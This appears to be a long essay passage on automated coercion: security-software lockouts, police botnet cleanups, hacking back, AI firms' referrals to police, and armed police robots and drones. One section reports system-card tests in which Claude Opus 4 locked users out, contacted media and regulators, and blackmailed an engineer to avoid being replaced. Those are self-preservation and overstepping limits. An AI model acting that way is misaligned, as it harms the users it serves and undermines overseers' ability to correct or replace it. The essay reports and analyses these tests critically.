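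An appeal helps only people who open the letter, understand it and reply in time. Those who do not are often ill, in debt or unable to read the language, yet the Dutch system triples their fines and MiDAS issued fraud findings against them. Officers look at every Dutch camera photograph before a fine goes out, but a surcharge follows automatically if nobody replies. Some of that effort would probably do more good if it went into phoning or visiting people who haven't replied to find out why.

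## When does defending a computer system become coercion?

A program that defends a computer network can lock an employee out of her account within minutes, and she can object only afterwards, whereas a Dutch driver has six weeks to contest a fine before she has to pay it. Security teams accept such lockouts because an intruder with one stolen password can reach other machines, copy files and encrypt them before anybody has read the first warning.

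### From the log to the lockout

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. It works from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, file changes and network connections. Detection software searches the logs and raises an alert when it finds known signs of an attack or unusual behaviour, such as an accountant logging in at 3 a.m. from a country she has never visited. An analyst then decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is, a step called triage. The software may also recommend a response.

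If the attack looks real, the team isolates a computer, account or connection to stop the attack from spreading, a step called containment. During recovery, staff remove the intruder's tools, restore damaged files and give people their accounts back. *NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3* (Larson, 2025) describes much the same sequence in an older guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide's replacement (NIST, 2025) makes responding to attacks part of an organisation's general risk management.

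Triage is hard because most alerts turn out to be harmless. In a 2022 study of analysts at work, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic found that many alarms were "benign triggers", where the software had correctly spotted something odd that had an innocent explanation, such as an accountant being on holiday.

Microsoft's security product Defender can respond to an attack without an analyst. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from computers, logins, email and online applications into one incident. It then identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls and cuts them off. This is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software acts and then informs a person.

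Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99% for containment. This figure is precision, the share of detections that are correct, so it does not measure how many attacks the software misses. Microsoft itself decides which detections were correct, using software and expert review. The figure is also an average across its customers and may not hold for a company with unusual working habits. However, Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before release to find mistakes before they lock anyone out.

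Defender can restrict a suspicious account in two ways. "Contain user" blocks the account's connections to protected devices but leaves the account open. Microsoft says this action tries to preserve normal work. "Disable user" suspends the account. Staff then see a yellow banner on the incident page and can restore the account by choosing "enable user", according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. They can also exempt accounts in advance, which Microsoft advises against.

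Microsoft concludes that customers keep full control. They do control the recovery, but they have no say in an individual lockout before it happens.

### How much the speed is worth

In August 2023, intruders entered the network of a medical research lab at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. According to Microsoft, which chose to publicise the case, its Defender software contained the account they were using before they did any damage. Few teams would have had an analyst ready to approve that step at that hour.

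Microsoft says it takes three minutes on average to disrupt a ransomware attack. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, found that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another. An alert analyst could stop an intruder moving at that speed, but the fastest took 51 seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to respond.

Wider measures also favour automation. In IBM's 2025 survey of data breaches, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner than those that used none. James Bono and Alec Xu, two Microsoft researchers, found in 2024 that teams resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's AI assistant, which mainly advises analysts. Neither comparison was randomised, and organisations that buy such tools may also have better staff.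 The second result also suggests that teams can gain some of the speed without letting software act alone.

False containment can do serious harm when one mistake repeats across many machines. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a vital Windows file for a virus and quarantined it, which crippled computers around the world. Some Rhode Island hospitals stopped treating emergency patients who had no serious injuries, and Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. Attackers may also cause such failures deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training body, that an intruder could in some conditions use the new function to disable every account.

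### The payroll clerk in the hotel

Suppose a payroll clerk is working from a hotel abroad. She logs in through an unfamiliar network on a new phone, creates a rule that files all messages from the bank in one folder, and emails 40 colleagues about their account details. Each step is innocent, but criminals who take over payroll accounts do the same things, so the security software disables her account.

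The clerk loses her email, her files and the program she uses for calls. The helpdesk tells her to submit a form, which she can't open without her account. Her manager gets through to the security team at 10.30 a.m., and an analyst phones her, checks the hotel booking and restores the account at 1.07 p.m. By then she has missed the bank's noon deadline, so 300 people will receive their wages a day late.

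Whether the lockout made sense for the company depends on what it knew at 9.07. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, A the extra damage that an attacker would do while the company waited for a person, and C the cost of locking out an innocent employee. Acting at once is cheaper on average if:

p > C / (A + C)

If A is €49,500 and C is €500, the threshold is 1%. A company that considers only its own costs would be willing to lock out almost 99 innocent employees to stop one attacker. Microsoft claims 99% precision, which is far better for employees because only one lockout in 100 is wrongful. But if the account belongs to a nurse who needs it to see which drugs a patient can take, C could easily equal A, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

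The lockout defends the company against an intruder, but it is coercive towards the clerk because it takes away an account she was entitled to use. The coercion is light because she is still being paid and will have the account back by the afternoon. The drivers whom Uber shut out over suspected fraud lost their income as well as their accounts. The clerk's case would become more serious if her employer treated the alert as evidence of misconduct and suspended her.

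A company can reduce this harm without slowing the software down much. It can use the narrower form of containment first, keep a phone line that works without an account, and make an analyst responsible for reviewing each lockout within, say, 15 minutes. With these measures, the clerk would have been delayed by minutes, and everyone would have been paid on time.

Microsoft now also offers "predictive shielding", which forecasts where an attacker will go next and restricts access there in advance. A user may therefore lose access because of an attack that has not reached her account, much as residents of a high-ranking box in Los Angeles got extra patrols. But the forecast starts from an intruder already inside the network, and the restriction can end with the attack.

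### Who feels each response?

A defender's options become more coercive as they reach further beyond the defender's own property and take more from other people.

| Response | Who feels it | Defence or coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic at one's own boundary | Outsiders who want to connect | Defence, unless they have a right to get in |
| Isolate one's own computer | The employee who uses it | Mostly defence |
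| Suspend a user | The account holder | Coercion if she was entitled to the account |
| Seize a domain | Its owner, and anyone whose website or email depends on it | Coercion |
| Alter a stranger's computer | Its owner, who is often a victim of the same attacker | Coercion, though often light |
| Strike back | Whoever owns the machine that the attack seems to come from | Coercion |

Whether blocking access is coercive depends less on the barrier than on whether the person blocked has a right to what is behind it. When a bank's firewall blocks a stranger who is guessing passwords, he loses nothing that belonged to him. If the same rule blocks a travelling customer, she can't reach her own money.

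A domain is a name, such as a website's address, that directs computers to a server. Criminals often use domains to send orders to infected machines, so whoever takes over the name can cut the connection. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a US court to give it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers use its addresses to reach their own computers. Microsoft wanted to block about 18,000 addresses that criminals were using and let legitimate traffic through, but its servers could not handle the traffic, and No-IP said that 1.8 million customers lost service. The judge signed the order after hearing only from Microsoft, and No-IP learned of it when its domains stopped working.

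### Police code on other people's machines

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal or a spy. Taking over the servers used to control them doesn't remove the malicious software from the victims' machines, so police have begun to remove it themselves.

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a program that spread by email and let other criminals into the machines it infected. The US Justice Department estimated that it had infected 1.6 million computers in under a year. European police used the captured servers to send the infected computers a file that cut them off from the criminals and removed Emotet on 25 April. More than 45,000 of those computers were in the United States, and the FBI stressed that foreign police, not its own agents, had sent them the file.

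American agents did act directly that April. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had broken into email servers running the company's Exchange software and left behind web shells, small scripts that let an intruder control a server from a web browser. Many owners had removed the web shells after public warnings, but hundreds had not. With a warrant from a federal court in Texas, the FBI used the hackers' passwords to reach the remaining web shells, copied the shells as evidence and sent the servers a command to delete them. It did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for other malicious software, and it tried to tell the owners afterwards.

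The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and Netgear routers in American homes and small offices. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used it to hide their origin while they broke into infrastructure such as power and water systems. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the malicious software from hundreds of routers and blocked their contact with the botnet. The FBI had first tested its commands on the same router models. Owners could undo the block by restarting the router, but this also left the router open to reinfection.

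Deleting malware from a stranger's computer takes away nothing she wants, but it still overrides her control of the machine. This is easier to justify in these cases because the commands were narrow and most owners could not realistically have acted in time. Court approval also helped, but it covered a category of computers, not each machine. Since 2016, US rules have let a single judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in many districts at once, so no judge considered whether a particular router was keeping a medical alarm online.

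Japan has gone further with a law, passed in May 2025, that lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces enter and disable servers used for serious cyber attacks, including servers abroad. The government may also analyse technical data about international internet traffic, such as addresses, but not the content of messages. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, though officials can act first and report afterwards if there is no time. The government planned to have the whole system working by 2027.

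The Japanese law targets the server an attacker is using, before the worst of the attack, whereas the FBI cleaned up victims' machines. The Japanese approach could prevent more harm, but the server may belong to an innocent company in a country that never agreed to the operation. The exception for urgent cases may also end up covering most cases, because attacks that justify entering a foreign server will often be urgent.

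### Should companies be free to strike back?

Active defence is cyber defence that goes beyond blocking attacks and can include acting on machines that belong to others. A private company hacks back when it breaks into an attacker's computer to retrieve data or do damage.

US law largely forbids victims of a cyberattack from hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter or damage someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for self-defence. In 2015 Congress allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's. Representative Tom Graves first introduced a bill in 2017 that would have let victims who notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify him, interrupt the attack or destroy stolen files, but it never passed.

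A bill introduced in the House in August 2025 would revive the idea in another form by letting the president license private parties to pursue cybercriminals, as governments once licensed privateers. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks. A company that took the strategy as permission to hack back would still risk prosecution, because a strategy cannot suspend a criminal statute.

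Supporters of hacking back argue that the police cannot help most victims. The attackers are often in countries that will not extradite them, and the victim's security team may understand the attack better than any officer. Victims who hack back can also find evidence that helps protect others. *The New York Times* reported that after hackers entered Google's systems in 2009, its engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that seemed to be the source. They found evidence there of attacks on at least 33 other companies, and nobody prosecuted Google for getting into the computer.

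Hacking back differs from chasing a thief down the street to recover a bag, a comparison supporters also make, because the victim of a cyber attack usually cannot see the thief. Suppose a bank is attacked from 500 addresses, all hijacked home routers like those in the KV botnet. If the bank disables them, it cuts off 500 households while the attacker moves to other machines. Stolen data also differs from a stolen bag because the thief may have made copies.

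Retaliation can also hit people who took no part. Blue Security, an Israeli company, sent spammers a flood of complaints on behalf of its customers. In May 2006 a spammer responded by attacking its website. When the company redirected visitors to its blog, the attack traffic went there too and knocked out the blog's host, which served millions of other people. Blue Security closed within weeks. If an attacker works for a government, a military unit could respond, and the company that struck back will have started a conflict it can't end.

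Automation would make these problems worse, because a system that strikes back within seconds leaves no time to find out whose computer it is hitting. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* about an agency program called MonsterMind that would detect foreign attacks and could retaliate without human involvement. He objected that attackers can make an attack from one country appear to come from another. The agency did not comment.

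The case for letting hacked companies gather information is stronger than the case for letting them do damage, but in both cases the company decides for itself to enter someone else's property. Court orders offer much of the benefit, because the company can contribute its knowledge while a judge decides what it may do. The No-IP case shows that judges need to hear from someone other than the company, even if only an independent expert who can estimate the effect on bystanders.

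### An assistant that turns on its user

In the examples so far, the software has acted for the owner of a network. An AI model that works as someone's assistant may have access to their email and files, and it could use that access against them.

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. Some tests gave the model control of a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and an instruction to act boldly or take initiative. In these tests it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. In one, it was working for a fictional drug company, found signs of falsified clinical trial data and wrote to US regulators.

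Another test came closer to coercion in its oldest sense. Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and that he was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead, even though the new model supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. A month later, the company reported that models from several of its competitors also resorted to blackmail in similar tests. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

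In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out how its model Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude to practically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. Claude may raise concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue. Anthropic accepts that an exemplary human professional might sometimes go further, but says it restricts Claude because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI systems.

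OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars its models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. If someone is in imminent danger, the model should point this out in the conversation, but it should not look for harm to prevent or take extreme action on its own. An agent should also stay within the scope its user has agreed to. Both documents describe what the companies train for, and neither can guarantee what a model will do.

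The best argument against these limits is that they require a model to stay silent about a falsified drug trial that could kill patients, when a human employee who did the same might be complicit. But the employee can ask a colleague, check the original records and wait a week, while a model may see only one folder of emails, where somebody could plant false documents to make it lock out a rival. A company may also run the same model in millions of conversations, so a fault in its judgement would produce many false accusations at once.

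The rules do not prevent a company from giving a model the authority to disable accounts as part of its security team. The payroll clerk would be no better off than with Defender, but she would know the act was her employer's. The employer would have chosen to give the model that power over its own network, and could be held to account for misusing that power.

### From a conversation to the police

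OpenAI tells its models not to report users, but the company sometimes reports them itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Automated tools scan conversations for signs of violence and other misuse, and trained staff review the ones they flag. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement, sometimes after consulting mental health experts. Users can appeal bans.

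The scan is analytic, and a ban takes away a service the user can usually replace. A referral is advice to the police, who decide whether to act on it, but it can have much heavier consequences for the user than a ban. OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral.

OpenAI also imposes some lighter restrictions automatically. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under measures announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. In November, OpenAI added a 24-hour lockout for attempts to obtain sexual material involving children. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

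### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her account the previous June. After human reviewers examined it, the company banned her but did not tell the police.

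O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not referred her because staff had not found the credible and imminent planning it required. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria because someone may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time in the chat. It would have referred her under the new criteria. The ban had also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, as she had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

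*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. If the report is right, human review worked in the sense that people recognised a danger, but the leaders' threshold for contacting the police determined the outcome.

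British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province also accuses the company of designing an unsafe product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the authorities. It is uncertain whether a warning would have changed anything. Police said they had visited the home over mental health concerns before the shooting and had once removed guns that they later returned. A report about violent conversations might have prompted another visit, or simply been filed with earlier reports.

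US law does not clearly require an AI company to warn anyone. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person, and many states have adopted similar duties. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, law professor Bryan Choi points out that a chatbot lacks the special relationship on which a therapist's duty depends. Fellow law professor Chinmayi Sharma adds that therapists have training and licences for this kind of judgement, and that monitoring software could flag minority groups more often. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect a police visit to follow.

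### Fifty-four days in Brazil

A referral in the same year shows the opposite risk. Over two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The state police arrested him on 19 June, three days after receiving the case. According to Prensa Libre's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a BBC report in Spanish, the police believed he planned to kill the boy by the 20th.

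Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at the man's property. The police said this corroborated what OpenAI had given them. His lawyer said the man had been talking nonsense to a chatbot. A judge could not easily settle the matter from the chat because, his lawyer told the BBC, OpenAI had provided only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

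The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody because the investigation had taken too long. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. Prosecutors had not charged him. In Brazil, planning a crime is normally not an offence until someone starts to carry it out.

The police had good reason to go to the farm at once, because a child's life appeared to be at risk within days. Holding the man for almost eight weeks is harder to defend unless the bottles or his phone supported the threat, and the police were still waiting for results from both when he was released. OpenAI's information justified urgent questions and protection for the boy, much as an unconfirmed gun alert can justify approaching someone, but it could not establish whether the man meant what he wrote.

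### How many wrong referrals are acceptable?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September 2026. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Reports about child abuse are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, all to the US clearing house for such material. American law requires these reports, and the images are usually illegal in themselves, so nobody has to guess what the user intends to do, as they must with a referral about violence. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted by TechCentral.ie, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist from a murderer,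 and that a credible threat shows only in patterns across several conversations.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are about to attack someone. Software flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else, which produces 450 true flags and about 50,000 false ones. If reviewers refer 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, the police hear about 360 dangerous people and 500 harmless ones.

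If the company then loosens its criteria, as OpenAI did, reviewers might refer 90% of the true cases and 3% of the false ones. The police would hear about 45 more attackers and 1,000 more harmless people. Most people would probably accept this if a referral led to a conversation at the door, but far fewer would if it led to weeks in custody. A company therefore needs to know what the police will do with a referral before it can choose a sensible threshold.

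OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. It should also publish how many of the people it referred turned out to be dangerous. To know that, it would need the police to report back on each case, including those where the person was only writing fiction.

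## Should a machine use physical force on a person?

Physical force can kill, and a death can't be reversed the way a frozen account or a fine can. Police use robots mostly to carry cameras, handle bombs and enter places officers would rather avoid, and rarely to use force. In the documented cases where police have used a robot to hurt someone, a person controlled it and decided when it would strike.

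*Regulating Police Robots*, by the American lawyers Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes several levels of human control over a robot. An officer may steer a robot that avoids obstacles by itself, send it somewhere and watch, or leave it to patrol alone. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target based on sensor readings, without anyone approving the strike. Under this definition, a drone that flies itself to a building is not an autonomous weapon if it fires only when a person orders it to.

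### From Dallas to the Taser drone

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the wall he was hiding behind and set off the explosive, killing him. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that proposes rules for police, knows of no other case in which US police have killed someone with a robot.

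Officers controlled the robot throughout, so using a bomb was as much a human decision as a sniper's shot would have been. The police chief, David Brown, said every other option would have put officers in grave danger. Johnson had threatened to kill more of them and claimed to have planted bombs. But he was also cornered, and police can keep a robot outside a room for as long as its battery lasts. Two months later, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect.

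A 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve military equipment, so San Francisco's police had to write down what their robots could do. In November 2022, the city's board of supervisors voted to let police kill with a robot if lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later. Oakland police dropped a similar plan.

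Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a Taser drone to stop school shootings. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's AI ethics board had recently voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of such a drone. The company paused the project within days, but nine of the board's 12 members resigned anyway. They objected that Axon had bypassed them, and they saw no realistic chance that the drone would stop mass shootings.

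Friedman, who had sat on that board, and his co-authors report that Axon has not ruled out the idea. Axon has since bought a company whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five blasts of 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun shot.

### Thirty-nine drones in a high school

The company Campus Guardian Angel has taken up the idea of school drones, using pepper balls instead of Tasers. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test them with about $550,000 from each state. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, has 1,700 pupils and planned to install 39 drones in armoured boxes in its hallways. Each drone is about the size of a pizza and can make piercing noises, fire pepper balls and ram an attacker at high speed.

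Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a system in which a member of staff presses a panic button to alert drone pilots in Austin, Texas, about 1,000 miles away. One person on the pilots' team tracks the attacker, another picks the best views from the school's cameras, and another finds the school's police officer. They work with a tactical commander, who usually has hostage rescue experience, and four more people talk to police and teachers. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60.

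*Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that by October 2026 nobody had used the drones in a real shooting, and at least five of the schools did not yet have a working system. The pilots ask police for permission to act, but in an emergency they do not wait for an answer. A private employee in another state may therefore decide to use force on someone in a public school.

A human is in the loop but has only seconds to establish who the attacker is. The person with a gun in the corridor could be a plainclothes police officer or one of the trained staff Florida allows to carry weapons at school. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, adds that an attacker might shoot at a small moving drone and hit pupils fleeing behind it. It also points out that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins.

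Still, if someone is already shooting children, pepper and a collision with a drone are mild compared with the bullets police would use, and police usually take minutes to arrive. The doubts are whether the drones work and how often the pilots would pick the wrong person. Before installing anything, schools could test both in drills with moving actors, real crowds and an armed "teacher" whom the pilots don't know about.

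### Crowd control by remote control

In September 2022, the Israeli army mounted a remote-controlled weapon above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Its software, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, tracks a person and keeps the weapon aimed, while a soldier at a screen decides whether to fire. The army said it was testing the weapon for dispersing crowds and would not use live ammunition. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that similar weapons stood above the al-Aroub refugee camp, where witnesses said they had fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at young people throwing stones.

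An army uses these weapons to do the work of riot police. Software does most of the aiming, but a soldier still has to fire. Because aiming is the difficult part, automating it lets the soldier fire more often and with less effort.

Police have also used remote-controlled drones against crowds. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. *Tear gassing by remote control*, a survey of gas launchers for drones and ground robots, explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement, including riot control.

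### Has a police machine chosen its own target?

There is no documented case of a police system that selected a person and used force on them without a human decision. Isaacs and colleagues found that, as of 2023, robots helped with arrests but did not make them independently. The nearest example is an automatic tear gas machine triggered by a possible robbery, described in The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015). The machine was on sale, but that does not establish that any police force has used it. Police may keep some systems secret, but force leaves victims and often video, so the lack of any known case is reasonable evidence that such systems are rare or unused.

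Private citizens, however, built crude versions long ago. A spring gun is a firearm set to fire when someone opens a door or trips a wire. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser badly injured in the leg by a shotgun that the owners had rigged in an empty farmhouse. Three years later, in *People v. Ceballos*, California's Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose garage trap had shot a 16-year-old in the face. The man argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been there. The court replied that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while a mechanical device has no mercy or discretion.

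A modern camera could distinguish a burglar from a firefighter more often than a tripwire can. That would answer part of the court's objection, but someone would still have to show that the camera could detect when force was no longer necessary.

### Necessary at that moment

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020). Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, pepper spray and sponge rounds, are designed to subdue people without killing them. The guidance avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill.

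The advance version, United Nations (2019), allows force only if no reasonable alternative appears available "at that moment". Officers must use the minimum force that will work, and the likely harm must be proportionate to the threat. They may not use force as punishment, or risk moderate or severe injury just to gain obedience from someone who is passively resisting. States must also regulate private security companies, which would include one that flew armed drones.

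Suppose a man with a knife is walking towards passengers on a railway platform. An officer may lawfully use pepper spray to stop him. If the man drops the knife and kneels before the officer sprays, using the spray becomes unlawful. Whoever controls the spray has to notice and understand the change.

Two UN documents address machines that decide for themselves whether to use force. In 2016 Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, UN experts on assembly and on unlawful killing, reported that officers must "remain personally in control" of the release of force at protests. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against people at an assembly. Kiai and Heyns's wording would cover a drone that chose whom to pepper-spray, but the committee's would not clearly cover it.

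At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The group wants the treaty to cover policing as well as war, but most of the talks so far have concerned war. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues that the law of war would often not be the main law governing these weapons. It also argues that human rights law requires force to be justified against each individual, so police could not program a machine to strike everyone who crosses a line.

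### What American law leaves open

A 2018 US federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. The law defines a dangerous weapon as one that can readily cause death or serious injury, so it may not cover pepper. The agency also does not regulate flights inside buildings. Isaacs and colleagues counted only seven states with laws on arming police drones in 2023. One of them, North Dakota, bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

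California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, AB 2681, that would have made it illegal to make, sell or operate a robotic device with a weapon, with no exception for police, according to DroneXL, a drone industry news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force, for example to drive armed suspects out of a building. The American Civil Liberties Union accused him of putting the police lobby and weapons makers ahead of residents' safety.

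Newsom's example justifies adding a narrow exception to the bill rather than rejecting all of it. Lawmakers could let police use a robot to send gas into a room where an armed suspect is refusing to come out, while still banning guns and explosives on robots and any machine that chooses its own target.

A bill before the New York City Council would ban only the city's police department from using an armed robot, threatening to use one, or using any robot in a way that is substantially likely to injure someone, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026). Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced it on 30 April. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that department policy already bars armed robots, but a police commissioner can change a policy more easily than a law. By late June the bill had six sponsors in a 51-member council, according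 to intro.nyc's page *Jennifer Gutiérrez*.

The bill leaves out drones, according to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026). It would stop police from putting pepper spray on a robot dog but not on a drone, which is faster and harder to outrun. San Francisco's 2022 rule has a different gap, because it bans only deadly force. EFF wants one rule that covers both drones and ground robots, and both less-lethal and deadly force.

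Other states have tried to restrict weaponized robots, so far mostly without success. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes bills in New York, Massachusetts, Montana and Rhode Island, none of which had passed when the article was written. The Massachusetts bill would have exempted police bomb squads, while Montana's would have applied to local police.

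### Promises from the suppliers

Companies that sell robots can set limits where the law does not. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Boston Dynamics makes the robot dog that New York's police call Digidog. Its competitor Ghost Robotics, which did not join the pledge, has demonstrated a robot with a firearm.

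Such promises can weaken. Skydio supplies drones to many US police forces. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict its customers, which goes further than Bry's words, since his answer concerned soldiers rather than police. But EFF is right that company ethics currently provide much of the restraint that laws should provide.

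AI companies set their own limits on weapons and policing uses. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to develop or use weapons, and prohibit automating high-stakes law enforcement decisions without human review. In 2024, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. The news site Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its terms restrict domestic surveillance.

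These terms would do little to stop someone who wanted to build a machine that aims at people, because a drone can find a person in a video without a chatbot. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast and free program that recognises objects in images, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Anyone can still download YOLO, and no company can cut off a police force or vendor that runs it on its own computers.

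### Can a machine judge when force is necessary?

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not meet the legal tests for force because they would miss cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and could not weigh a suspect's mental state or talk him into surrendering. People might also behave differently in front of a machine. A frightened man may freeze or run because he doesn't know what it will do, and the machine may classify this as a threat. At a protest, it would have to tell a real weapon from a mock one, and the person who started a fight from the person defending himself.

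The organisation doubts that machines will ever read people as well as people do. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. Officers also misread people, so a fair test would compare their errors with those of machines in the same situations. Nobody has published such a comparison for police weapons. The Human Rights Committee rightly says that states should not use autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use respects the right to life.

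That burden is heavy because real attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 schools connect a gun detector directly to pepper drones. Each school has one false alert a year, and there is one real attack across all 1,000 schools every ten years. The drones would spray 10,000 innocent people for every real attacker. The gun detector at Kenwood High School mistook Taki Allen's crisp packet for a gun. If it had controlled a drone, the drone might have sprayed him before anyone looked at the image.

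Human approval adds little if it is rushed, so a remote operator needs at least a clear picture, sound, and enough time to see whether the person is still a threat.

### A robot can wait

Supporters of armed robots first cite self-defence. But Isaacs and colleagues argue that firing at a police robot does not justify the force that firing at an officer would, because an officer may have to shoot to survive, while a robot has no life to protect. They apply the same reasoning to frisks, which US law allows mainly to protect officers from hidden weapons.

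An operator at a safe distance can take longer to decide, wait for a negotiator or choose a weaker weapon. Officers often cannot use a Taser on someone with a gun because they would have to get too close, but a robot could. The UN guidance advises officers to postpone contact if this makes violence less likely and puts nobody else at risk.

The best example of this advantage is the unarmed camera drones that police in Chula Vista, California, send to emergency calls. The information they provide has made those calls safer. When a caller reported a man waving a gun, the drone operator saw that the object was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The drones reach the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers, and in nearly a quarter of cases the department did not need to send an officer.

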